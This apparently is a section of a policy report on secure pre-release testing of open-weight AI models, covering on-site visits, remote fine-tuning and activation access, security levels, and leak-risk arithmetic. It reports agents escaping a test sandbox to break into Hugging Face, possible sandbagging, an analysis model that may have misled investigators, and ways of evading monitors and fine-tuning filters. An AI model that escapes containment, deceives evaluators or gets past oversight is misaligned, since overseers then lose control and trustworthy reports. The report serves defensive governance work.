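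### Which kinds of access carry which risks

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to match each kind of access with the losses it could cause. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The paper lists seven types of access and seven categories of risk, with a separate column for "weaponisation", meaning the harm someone does with the model afterwards.

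The ratings don't measure how much damage a leak would do. They measure how much a type of access contributes to a given risk:

- High means that the access is a primary mechanism, without which the attack would be significantly harder.
- Medium means that the access meaningfully helps the attack but isn't the main route.
- Low means that the contribution is indirect or limited.

Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and the advice of experts, whom they consulted individually and in three online workshops between October and December 2025. The table below gives their ratings for five of the eight columns. A dash means they gave no rating.

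| Type of access | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of how it was made | Manipulation of the model | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading answers | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | Medium | High |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
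| Training data | – | High | Medium | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Tools and surrounding software | – | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to the model's internals is the riskiest type of access. They give it four high ratings, more than any other type, for manipulation, bypassing safety measures, weaponisation and access that outlasts the test. This seems to be a problem for open-weight testing, because only tests that change the weights address what a hostile downloader could do.

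For an open-weight model, though, most of those ratings matter much less. Hurel and colleagues use "model manipulation" to mean altering the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger, so that every later user gets the altered version. That is a serious danger if evaluators can change the copy that serves customers, but it mostly disappears if they change a separate, isolated copy and the developer publishes the untouched original. The developer still has to publish the right file, but this is easy to check. Before the tests, it can compute a hash of the original, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes, and then confirm that the file it publishes has the same hash.

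The ratings for safety bypass and weaponisation also matter less here, because everyone who downloads the model will have write access after publication. They apply in full only if the developer ends up withholding the model. The remaining risk is access that outlasts the test. This is a real problem for any remote account, but developers can reduce it with credentials that expire automatically, which Hurel and colleagues recommend for every type of access.

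For a developer worried about an early leak, the relevant column is the one for theft, where reading a model's internals is rated high and changing them only medium. The entry for theft through write access describes someone taking the weights after the safety training has been removed, which would leak a worsened test version. The medium rating shouldn't reassure anyone, because it applies to the route and not to the damage.

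The matrix is useful as a checklist, but it is weak evidence for how likely any of these losses is. The ratings are expert judgement, which Hurel and colleagues themselves call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and the workshops included staff from leading AI developers, who have reasons to see outside access as risky. (The 39 experts also included evaluators, who have the opposite incentive.)

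The paper's scope is a bigger limitation here, because Hurel and colleagues considered only closed models, and only testing by private evaluators and independent researchers. That excludes government testers such as UK AISI and CAISI, the likeliest recipients of a full copy. Some classifications are also debatable. The paper classifies the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure, which is fair from Meta's perspective, but whoever uploaded the files presumably did so deliberately.

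### RAND's security levels

How much protection a copy needs depends on who might want to steal it. The most widely used scale for this comes from RAND's 2024 report, which covers theft of weights but not other attacks on AI companies.

RAND says model weights are an attractive target because stealing them takes far less than reproducing them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and reproducing its weights would take that money as well as the data and the know-how. An attacker who steals them needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

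For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and listed the ways they could get the weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number of methods at 38. RAND generally included a method only if it found a case in which someone had used it successfully, but it made exceptions for a few that experts expected soon or knew about from secret cases. The experts also estimated how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. Like RUSI's experts, they relied on judgment, but they had more real attacks to draw on.

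From this RAND derived five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and described for each a set of measures that would roughly achieve it. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains the scale in plain words:

- At SL1 a developer can fend off amateurs.
- At SL3 it can withstand organised cybercriminals and insiders.
- At SL5 it can hold out even when it is a government's priority target.

SL2 and SL4 fall in between. The speaker also calls open weights "a whole other situation" and leaves them aside.

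*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for data centres at the top level. It describes SL5 as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions, whose techniques may be years ahead of what is publicly known. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for buildings in which companies could run finished models with that level of security. The design includes data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have adapted the five levels to training secrets. They expect that at the top two levels developers would need isolated facilities and limits on staff travel and communication, and that some measures could take years and require government help.

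RAND wrote for companies that keep large models private and sell access to them, and two of its assumptions don't carry over to an open-weight model before release. The first is that leading models take up terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. Open-weight models are often smaller. At two bytes per weight, a model with 65 billion weights takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The second assumption is that the model must always be online for customers, which makes it hard to isolate. A test copy has no customers, so its holder can cut it off from the internet entirely. Isolation probably helps defence more than the smaller size helps theft, provided the evaluator actually isolates the copy.

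RAND also wrote its recommendations for AI companies, not for the evaluators they work with. If a developer at SL3 shares its weights with a small non-profit at SL1, organised criminals who couldn't have stolen them from the developer may be able to steal them from the non-profit.

SL3 seems a sensible target for most open-weight models before release, wherever the weights are stored. It is the level meant to stop insiders, and the LLaMA and Mistral leaks both seem to have come from people with permission to use the files. SL5 is hard to justify for a model that will most likely be public in a month, because a government that steals it gains only that month. The argument changes if early tests suggest that the developer may have to withhold the model, because a stolen copy would then be worth far more and the evaluators who found the problem would still have a copy.

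### Weighing a leak against a missed danger

A developer can reduce the chance of a leak by giving evaluators less access, but then they will miss more. A simple formula shows how the two risks trade off. It uses five quantities:

- d is the chance that the model is dangerous enough that the developer should withhold or change it.
- s is the chance that testing catches this, if it is true.
- p is the chance that the model leaks during testing.
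- H is the harm if a dangerous model becomes public.
- E is the cost of the early leak of a safe one.

The expected loss is then:

Expected loss = d × [(1 − s)H + s·p·H] + (1 − d)·p·E

The first part in the square brackets covers a dangerous model that the developer publishes because testing missed the danger. The second part covers a dangerous model that leaks even though testing catches the danger. The last term covers a safe model that leaks early.

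The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from data. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous (d = 0.1), a dangerous model does 100 units of harm (H = 100), and leaking a safe one early does 1 unit of harm (E = 1). Testing with prompts through an API catches 40% of dangerous models and leaks one model in a thousand. Giving evaluators a full copy catches 80% and leaks one in fifty.

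| | Danger missed | Danger caught, then leaked | Safe model leaked early | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API (s = 0.4, p = 0.001) | 6.0 | 0.004 | 0.0009 | about 6.0 |
| Full copy (s = 0.8, p = 0.02) | 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.018 | about 2.2 |

The full copy is much better than the API, even though it is 20 times as likely to leak. Nearly all of the loss in both rows comes from dangers that testing missed. The two options are equal only if the full copy's chance of leaking rises to about 45%. At a 2% chance of a leak, a full copy is worth giving if it raises the share of dangers caught from 40% to at least about 41%.

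The result depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only one in a thousand is dangerous and everything else stays the same, the break-even chance of a leak falls from 45% to about 4%. A developer should therefore care more about leaks if it has good reason to think its model is harmless, for example because stronger open models are already available.

The formula's most important omission is the leak of a test copy that evaluators have made more dangerous. It assumes that every leaked safe model is the file the developer was about to publish, with a loss of 1 unit. If evaluators have spent three weeks training a copy to be as good at hacking as possible, a leak of that copy could do much more harm, even though the developer was right to publish the original. Suppose the loss is 20 units and every leak includes such a copy. The expected loss with a full copy rises only from about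 2.2 to 2.5, but the break-even chance of a leak drops from 45% to about 15%. Evaluators can reduce this risk themselves by deleting the more dangerous versions as soon as they have the scores, or by keeping them on fewer machines than the original.

The formula also assumes that the developer acts on every warning and that no false alarms delay harmless models. It treats weights stolen by a government that keeps them to itself as if they had become public. It leaves out training secrets and the effect of a leak on later testing. After one bad leak, a developer might stop sharing anything with outsiders, which would lower s for every later model.

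The 80% figure is the least supported number in the example. Nobody has measured how often outside evaluators with a full copy catch a dangerous model, and the sandbagging game, in which testers with the weights judged at most two of five models correctly, shows that the rate could be far lower. Evaluators with a full copy don't need to catch 80% for the expected loss to be lower than with API prompting, but API prompting isn't the only alternative. If evaluators could run the same fine-tuning through a remote interface and catch 80% of dangers, with the leak chance still at one in a thousand, the expected loss would be about 2.0, slightly less than with a full copy.

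## What can evaluators do at the developer's own premises?

Evaluators can make full use of a model without receiving a copy if they work on the developer's machines at its premises. In an embedded assessment, they get roughly an employee's access to internal systems, staff and documents. A narrower visit might be two testers in a locked room with one model.

### How a visit works

In their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues collect safeguards from banking, nuclear inspection and other industries. Applied to a model awaiting release, those safeguards give roughly this procedure:

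1. The developer checks the evaluators' backgrounds, and the evaluators declare any financial or personal ties to the developer.
2. The two sides sign a contract. In it they settle which systems, documents and staff the evaluators may use, how they can ask for more, what they must keep secret and what they may publish. The developer can also promise not to sue them for good-faith testing within the agreed scope.
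3. The developer issues laptops that it manages, or provides a supervised room. Stricter sites take visitors' phones at the door and escort them.
4. The evaluators work on the developer's cluster, the linked machines on which it trains and runs models. They send prompts, training runs and inspection jobs to the machines that hold the weights and see the results on their screens. The developer logs all this and can cut them off.
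5. Someone screens whatever leaves the building, such as notes, score tables and the draft report.
6. At the end, the developer cancels the accounts, takes back the laptops and deletes the modified versions of the model.

When evaluators work on the developer's premises, the weights stay where they already were, so a non-profit with weak security can test a model without becoming the easiest place to steal it from. The altered copies that testers make by fine-tuning, including those made more dangerous on purpose, also stay on the developer's machines.

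With an employee's permissions, evaluators can in principle run every test that needs the weights, including fine-tuning with the developer's own code, reading and steering activations, pruning, and quantising. Being able to ask for help may matter just as much, because the engineers who found good fine-tuning settings are in the same building.

Charnock and colleagues leave pre-release testing out of their main recommendations because it typically needs only an API connection to the final checkpoint. That is reasonable for a closed model, but worst-case fine-tuning of an open-weight model needs more access, so pre-release testing of these models is one of the better reasons to be on site. An appendix to the paper lists pre-release testing as a further use of on-site access and notes that some developers may give visitors deeper access than they give remote testers.

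### What can still leak

An on-site visit protects the weights much better than it protects what evaluators learn there. The weights fill many gigabytes, while the scores, notes and report that evaluators take home usually fit in a few megabytes. The developer can therefore cap outgoing data from the evaluators' accounts at a tiny fraction of the model's size without hindering their work.

The main danger to the weights file is still a person with access. At the same assumed 0.1% chance per person, adding six evaluators to 20 employees raises the total chance of a leak from about 2.0% to about 2.6%. The real increase should be smaller if the evaluators' accounts can't export large files and the employees' accounts can.

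Weights can also leak through accounts that stay open after the visit. Attackers often first get into an organisation with stolen credentials, and leaked keys can stay valid for months, as Charnock and colleagues point out. In the Mythos case, outsiders got in with the credentials of someone at an evaluation contractor. An account is much less useful to a thief if it works only on a company laptop inside the building and expires on the last day of the visit.

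The model under test can also attack other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment through an internal server for software packages and broke into Hugging Face. Evaluators take a similar risk if they train a model to be as good at hacking as possible and run it on the developer's cluster. They should run it on machines with no network route to the internet or the rest of the company.

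Training secrets are harder to contain. Visitors may overhear a conversation, and employees may tell them more in a corridor than in a formal interview. Written records can end up in court. For example, a federal judge ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

### The visits of 2026

The first embedded assessment of an AI developer took place at Anthropic in March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an Anthropic employee started the collaboration. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed at least one within a day. The two sides made only tentative plans for a follow-up, and METR's public account describes no procedure for cases where Anthropic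 declines to fix a weakness.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt made the second visit, to OpenAI, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They describe the visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on July 29 and took no payment. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data.

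OpenAI gave the evaluators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. The evaluators also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. But they couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. The evaluators also had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't fetch it from the company's systems themselves.

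The day before the agreement, METR had published its own list of what such investigators need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not the main model. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

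### What followed the September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic had since become more open.

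The terms Anthropic announced for METR on October 15 are fairly generous. Staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to a passage quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material. Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides define in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

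The architecture exception would hinder tests on the weights, because evaluators who read activations need to know how the parts of the model fit together. An open-weight developer has little reason to copy the exception, since the model's architecture will soon be public.

| | METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 |
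|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | One person, three weeks | Three people, six days | Six people, continuing |
| Subject | Monitoring of internal AI agents | One incident, seven questions | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Access | Part of the live monitoring systems | Data on request, nine researchers, not the main model | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk team |
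| Control of publication | No right for Anthropic to approve METR's later industry-wide report | OpenAI could redact anything non-public beyond the outline of the engagement | No veto, narrow redactions that METR may criticise |

Only METR has this level of access at Anthropic. Reuters describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, although Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's access. An open-weight developer that copied this scheme should probably put its biology testers in the top tier, because misuse by people who download the model is the danger it can least control after release.

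On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies voluntarily pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and didn't mention Altman's promise.

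All of this concerns closed models, and mostly how the companies behave internally. The accounts of the two completed visits don't mention outsiders fine-tuning a model. They are good evidence that a company can host outsiders to work on site for days or weeks, but weak evidence that an outside team could do worst-case fine-tuning there before a release.

### Terms that affect the weights

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and they want the developer to give reasons for any refusal. Equal access protects the weights only as well as the developer's internal rules do. If its researchers can't copy a checkpoint to a laptop, visiting evaluators can't either. But an open-weight developer that expects to publish the weights soon may never have restricted internal copying, in which case equal access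 would let evaluators copy them too. That developer would have to tighten the rules for everyone or give evaluators narrower permissions.

A developer that strictly controls what leaves its premises can more easily let evaluators see more while they are there. It could ban off-site copies, have lawyers review the evaluators' notes, or have a third party hold the notes in escrow. Research centres that let scientists work on confidential health data screen results in a similar way. Escrow seems better than leaving the notes with the developer, who would then control the evidence for the evaluators' conclusions.

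A cooling-off period stops evaluators from joining the developer or a competitor for some time after the visit. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners can't take paid work for a year from banks they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with a rule like this, evaluators could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to go straight to a competitor. The rule protects training secrets but not the weights. It also makes recruiting harder in a field with few qualified people.

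The most important term is the one on redaction. Under Amodei's proposal, the developer may remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues also propose that evaluators state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

Evaluators of open-weight models should publish what the modified model could do but withhold how they modified it. A detailed account of how they made a closed model dangerous is of little use to attackers, who can't retrain it, but attackers can follow the same account for an open-weight model once its weights are released. "Commercially sensitive" is the category of withheld information most open to abuse, because almost any bad result just before a launch fits it.

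### Older inspections of secret material

Other fields have long let outsiders examine secrets on controlled premises. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank must provide secured offices and workstations in a lockable room. The inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems and follow a scope and timetable set in advance. In American patent cases, reviewers may read a company's source code on its secured computers at a law office. They can't take copies away, and every inspection is logged.

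Both arrangements have let outsiders study sensitive material without removing it, which is encouraging for weights. But both were designed for reading, and worst-case fine-tuning needs write access.

The inspectors also have more power than AI evaluators. The law backs bank supervisors and a court backs patent reviewers, while an AI evaluator relies on a contract that the developer was free not to sign. Even so, a patent reviewer sees the code that the company chose to load on the computer, and reading it doesn't by itself prove that the company's products run the same code. Bank inspectors can compare a bank's records with those of its customers and other banks, but AI evaluators have few outside records to check against, at least until the weights are public.

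### When the developer owns the machines

Evaluators who visit a developer run their tests on the developer's servers. The developer can see any data on them, and can run a different program from the one requested and return false results. Trask and colleagues use these two problems to explain why evaluators can't fully protect their tests on somebody else's servers.

Evaluators keep test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions. On site, every prompt passes through the developer's machines, and Trask and colleagues warn that an agreement not to log prompts can fail even if no one means harm. In biology and hacking, the questions themselves may also be hazardous.

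Evaluators can use part of their secret test set on site and save the rest until the weights are published. They can then run the saved questions on their own machines, where the developer never sees them. The result comes too late to stop the release, but it shows whether the first score was inflated. If evaluators need to use all their secret questions before release, they can use hardware that hides the tests from the machine's owner.

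The developer could also present a false or swapped model, which is less likely but harder to rule out. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two infeasible for now. Evaluators who can compare systems, documents and what staff tell them are harder to deceive than evaluators with only API access, but the developer still decides what they see.

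During their first two periods on site at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that the company had selected. They later received 1,196 chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check how complete these were, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check partly reduced their reliance on OpenAI's selection because they chose the sample themselves, although all the data still came from OpenAI.

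The evaluators were less able to check their tools. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors and couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Evaluators on site should bring their own analysis software where they can, or at least use a model from another company.

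With an open-weight model, unlike a closed one, evaluators can later check that the model they tested on site is the one the developer released. On site, an evaluator records the model's log-probabilities for a few hundred secret prompts. After release, the evaluator runs the same prompts on the published weights, and the numbers should match apart from small rounding differences. If they don't, the developer either changed the model after the test or showed the evaluator a different one. A developer that expects this check has much less to gain from swapping models. The check doesn't cover helpful-only or fine-tuned versions, which nobody publishes, but evaluators can repeat the fine-tuning on the public model and see whether they get similar results.

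### Competing for computers and staff

Outside tests use machines and people that the developer wants for its own work, especially just before a launch. The three visitors to OpenAI used roughly $400,000 in API credits over six days, mostly to analyse transcripts. They also asked for higher usage limits, which OpenAI granted from the second period on. Worst-case fine-tuning would need the processors that engineers use to finish the model. A developer could delay an awkward test, without refusing it, by leaving the job in a queue.

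The developer and evaluators can deal with this in the contract by reserving a fixed share of machines for the evaluators and naming an employee whose job is to help them. Starting early helps more. Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence, partly because vetting, accounts and legal terms are then already in place when something happens. For an open-weight release, a team already on site could practise fine-tuning on early checkpoints and save the pre-release window for the nearly final model.

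Keeping evaluators on site continuously uses scarce staff, because few organisations can do this work and staff on site can't evaluate other models. They may also grow too close to the developer. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluator's off-site staff review the findings. American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and a company that publishes a strong model every few months might justify something similar. For a company that releases one model a year, a team that arrives a month or two before the model is finished is probably enough.

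### Developers without a secure site

A visit adds security only if the developer has guarded offices, control over its own computers and staff to supervise guests. A small open-weight developer may have a dozen employees and rent its machines from a cloud company. Evaluators who travel to its office would connect to a data centre elsewhere. They would still benefit from the engineers' help and access to the training code, but the weights would be hardly safer than if the evaluators had connected remotely.

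Much of the work of hosting evaluators overlaps with taking on a new employee, as Charnock and colleagues note, so the burden isn't prohibitive even for a small company. The developer could also use the method from patent cases and put its own computer in a secure room at a law firm or another trusted third party. This creates one more copy of the weights, but the developer can keep it offline and erase it afterwards.

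Distance and politics are harder problems to solve. Some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. British or American evaluators who visited one of these companies would run their hacking and biology tests on machines under Chinese jurisdiction, and the company might suspect them of working for a rival state. Neither side seems likely to agree to such visits soon. Evaluators from the developer's own country could do the on-site work using methods that both countries' institutes have agreed on. Without such an agreement, foreign evaluators have to wait until the developer publishes the weights, then download and test them.

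## What can be tested through a remote interface?

Evaluators can train and inspect a model without visiting the developer if the developer sets up a service for this on its own servers. The evaluators send instructions over the internet, the servers do the computing, and only the results come back. Companies already sell services of this type, mostly to customers adapting a model to their business, and the better ones could support much of worst-case fine-tuning. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but every result reveals a little about them, so the developer has to decide how much to send back and in what form.

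### Running the training from outside

In the simplest fine-tuning service, the evaluator uploads examples, such as questions with the desired answers, and picks a few settings. The servers train the model by the developer's own method and store the result as a private version that the evaluator can query. OpenAI's fine-tuning services work like this. According to Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, this kind of service is great for someone who wants exactly that method but inflexible for anyone else.

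Tinker, a service from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines, gives the user control of the training itself. Going by the documentation, Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a session works roughly like this:

1. The evaluator writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer. It holds the training data and the loss function.
2. The program sends a batch of examples. The servers run the model on the batch, score its output with the loss function and work out how to adjust the model.
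3. The program tells the servers to make the adjustment.
4. Every so often, the program asks the partly trained model for answers, and the evaluator grades them.
5. When the scores stop rising, the evaluator saves the result and tests it in full.

Most common training methods fit this pattern, including reinforcement learning. To train a model to hack, the evaluator's program would run the model's commands on a practice machine and send the reward back with the next batch. The hidden answers would stay with the evaluator, although the developer could still see the text of the tasks. The commands would also run inside the evaluator's network instead of on the developer's cluster. That protects the developer, but the evaluator then has to keep the model contained, and a small non-profit may be worse at this than the developer.

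A service that only accepts data uses the developer's training recipe, which the evaluator can't change. Tinker's design lets the evaluator change nearly everything, so the evaluator is responsible for the settings and may choose them badly. A developer preparing for outside tests could avoid both problems by giving evaluators its own training script as a starting point.

Redwood Research guesses that about 90% of the researchers at leading companies whose work involves fine-tuning run their scripts on machines that hold the weights. If so, an outside evaluator with a Tinker-style account would be in a worse position to steal the model than most of the staff who work on it. Redwood Research suggests that companies use such interfaces internally for this reason. (Thinking Machines gave it early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports and the use of its name in the launch announcement.)

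### Adapters

Tinker fine-tunes only with LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights as they are.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67 million weights. Call it W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B × A

B has 8,192 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 8,192 columns. The user chooses r, which is called the rank. At rank 16, B and A have 131,072 numbers each, or 262,144 together, which is 1/256 of the original 67 million. Training changes only B and A. An adapter is the full set of these small matrices for every part of the model that the user wants to change. At the same ratio, an adapter for a model with 65 billion weights would hold about 250 million numbers and take up half a gigabyte.

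Since W is the same for everyone, the servers can keep one copy of the model and process several users' batches together. Before a release, three outside groups could each train their own adapter on the same frozen copy. Deleting a dangerous version then only requires deleting its adapter, which is a small file, and no evaluator can damage the original.

Adapters may not show the worst a hostile user could do. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that models trained with LoRA often give poorer answers than fully fine-tuned ones. Thinking Machines believes LoRA performs just as well in many important cases, especially in reinforcement learning, but the company sells the service. Adapters are probably good enough for finding hidden abilities, since Che and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both brought out such abilities with very little training.

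Adapter training gives weaker evidence when it fails. If a rank-16 adapter doesn't make a model better at virology, a larger change to the weights still might. Redwood Research thinks an interface like Tinker could easily support training all the weights, but the servers could then no longer combine different users' requests. A developer with a large cluster probably has enough computing power to run it that way for two or three evaluators over a few weeks.

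Tinker also lets users download their adapters, which is risky before a release. An adapter does nothing without the base model, so people may guard it less carefully than the weights. But once the base model is public, an evaluator who has downloaded a half-gigabyte adapter trained for hacking can use it to make the model better at hacking. Before a release, the developer should keep such adapters on its servers and let evaluators query them there.

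### Reading and steering activations from a distance

A training service returns answers and scores but doesn't let evaluators read activations or steer the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service, lets them do both. Northeastern University developed it with a computing centre at the University of Illinois.

NDIF works with a programming tool called NNsight, described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024). A researcher writes an experiment almost as if the model were on their own computer. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to the servers, which carry out the operations while the model runs and return whatever the researcher asked to save. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* gives an example in which a few lines of code, run on a model with a trillion weights, replace the output of one component, save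 a record of which earlier words the model was drawing on, and compute gradients for a measure the researcher chose. One session can therefore cover probing, steering and gradient-based tests.

NDIF hosts only models whose weights are already public, as NDIF's *The Fabric* explains. It exists to spare researchers the cost of the hardware, so it has no secret weights to protect. *NNsight and NDIF* lists access to the model's parameters, or weights, as a feature. On an unreleased model, that feature would let evaluators download the weights. A developer that adopted NNsight would have to switch it off and also monitor the results, because the evaluator's code runs alongside the weights and could return pieces of them disguised as measurements.

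In 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* recommended that developers build research APIs with fine-tuning, full output scores, a choice of sampling methods, versions that don't change during a project, and clear information about which model is answering. Its review of published research and interviews with researchers also found that studying a model's internals often requires permission to change them as well as read them. Tinker and NDIF now meet most of the technical requirements, but only the developer can promise to keep versions fixed and disclose which model is answering.

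### Inkling, the closest case so far

There seems to be no public account of outsiders fine-tuning an unreleased open-weight model, or reading its activations, through a remote interface. The closest case is probably Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines, which published the weights on July 15, 2026.

Four organisations had early access to Inkling, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons-related and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None found that Inkling added meaningful risk compared with existing open models. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and these did no better on weapons and hacking tests than comparable open models.

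The company says it did the fine-tuning itself. The work also seems narrower than OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, because it apparently stopped once the refusals were gone. As described, the Inkling study shows the model's existing knowledge, but not how much a determined user could add through further training.

This is a missed opportunity, because Thinking Machines runs one of the best services for finding out what can be tested remotely. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that customers could fine-tune Inkling on Tinker from launch day, so most of the engineering must have been ready a little earlier. From the outside, it looks as though Thinking Machines could have given FAR.AI an account two or three weeks before launch.

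The smaller Inkling-Small shows how long such a window might be. Thinking Machines previewed it on July 15 and planned to release the weights after testing. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates the release to July 30. That is 11 working days, about half the minimum Charnock and colleagues propose. An evaluator with a contract and account already in place could train a good number of adapters in that time.

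Thinking Machines wants hosted fine-tuning to become a regular stage between selling API access to a model and publishing its weights. The provider can monitor what people do, keep some guardrails and cancel accounts, although the company concedes that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than an ordinary API. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, had already suggested fine-tuning interfaces as a reversible way to gather evidence before irreversible decisions such as publishing weights. The idea is good as long as the developer treats the stage as a test that the model can fail, but it is mostly marketing if the developer has already announced a release date.

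OpenAI, by contrast, is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. A notice quoted in a forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, says that existing customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. A user in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, complained that the choice of models had already shrunk to versions of GPT-4.1 and, for reinforcement learning, o4-mini. OpenAI could still build a private service for evaluators of its next open-weight model, but it will have less of an existing product to adapt.

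### Filters that block the evaluators' own training

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) presents an automated auditor that providers could use to find harmful fine-tuning jobs submitted by outside users. The auditor is a language model that can read the training data and query the model before and after training. It then assigns the job a risk level.

Worst-case fine-tuning should trigger any such auditor, because the training data are deliberately harmful and a successful job produces a model that complies with almost anything. An evaluator who has to get past the filter will end up measuring how well the filter works, but people who download the weights won't face it. Charnock and colleagues therefore list "unfiltered fine-tuning" as a distinct kind of access.

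The developer can exempt one project instead of loosening the filter for everyone. It could name the people who may use the exemption, set an end date, and keep the auditor running to report suspicious jobs without stopping them. Someone would then still get an alert if a group that had agreed to test only hacking submitted a chemistry job.

An exempt account is an attractive target because a thief who took it over could train a dangerous version of the model and query it without obtaining the weights. The developer should at least restrict the account to particular devices and limit how much anyone can query the altered versions.

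The exemption probably weakens security less than it seems to, because filters are not a strong barrier. Redwood Research points out that a user might train a model to misbehave in ways the provider's monitors don't notice, and that nobody yet knows whether providers can reliably prevent or detect this.

A filter also has to read the evaluators' training data, so a remote interface exposes their secret questions to the developer, as on-site work does. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses this problem alongside the developer's wish to hide the weights, but makes a partial exception for developers with an open-weight strategy, who have less reason to hide them. Evaluators of these developers' models still have as much need to keep their tests secret, which is the main reason for interest in secure enclaves.

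### What evaluators still can't do or check

Some things that people do to a model at home don't fit through a remote interface:

- Changing the architecture, for example by cutting out layers. The service runs a fixed structure, and everything on the servers depends on it.
- Compressing the model by methods of their own. Redwood Research lists this among the kinds of research that may need the final weights.
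- Merging, which means combining the model's weights with those of another model. Somebody has to have both files in one place.
- Very long training runs, because a developer close to a launch has little computing power to spare.

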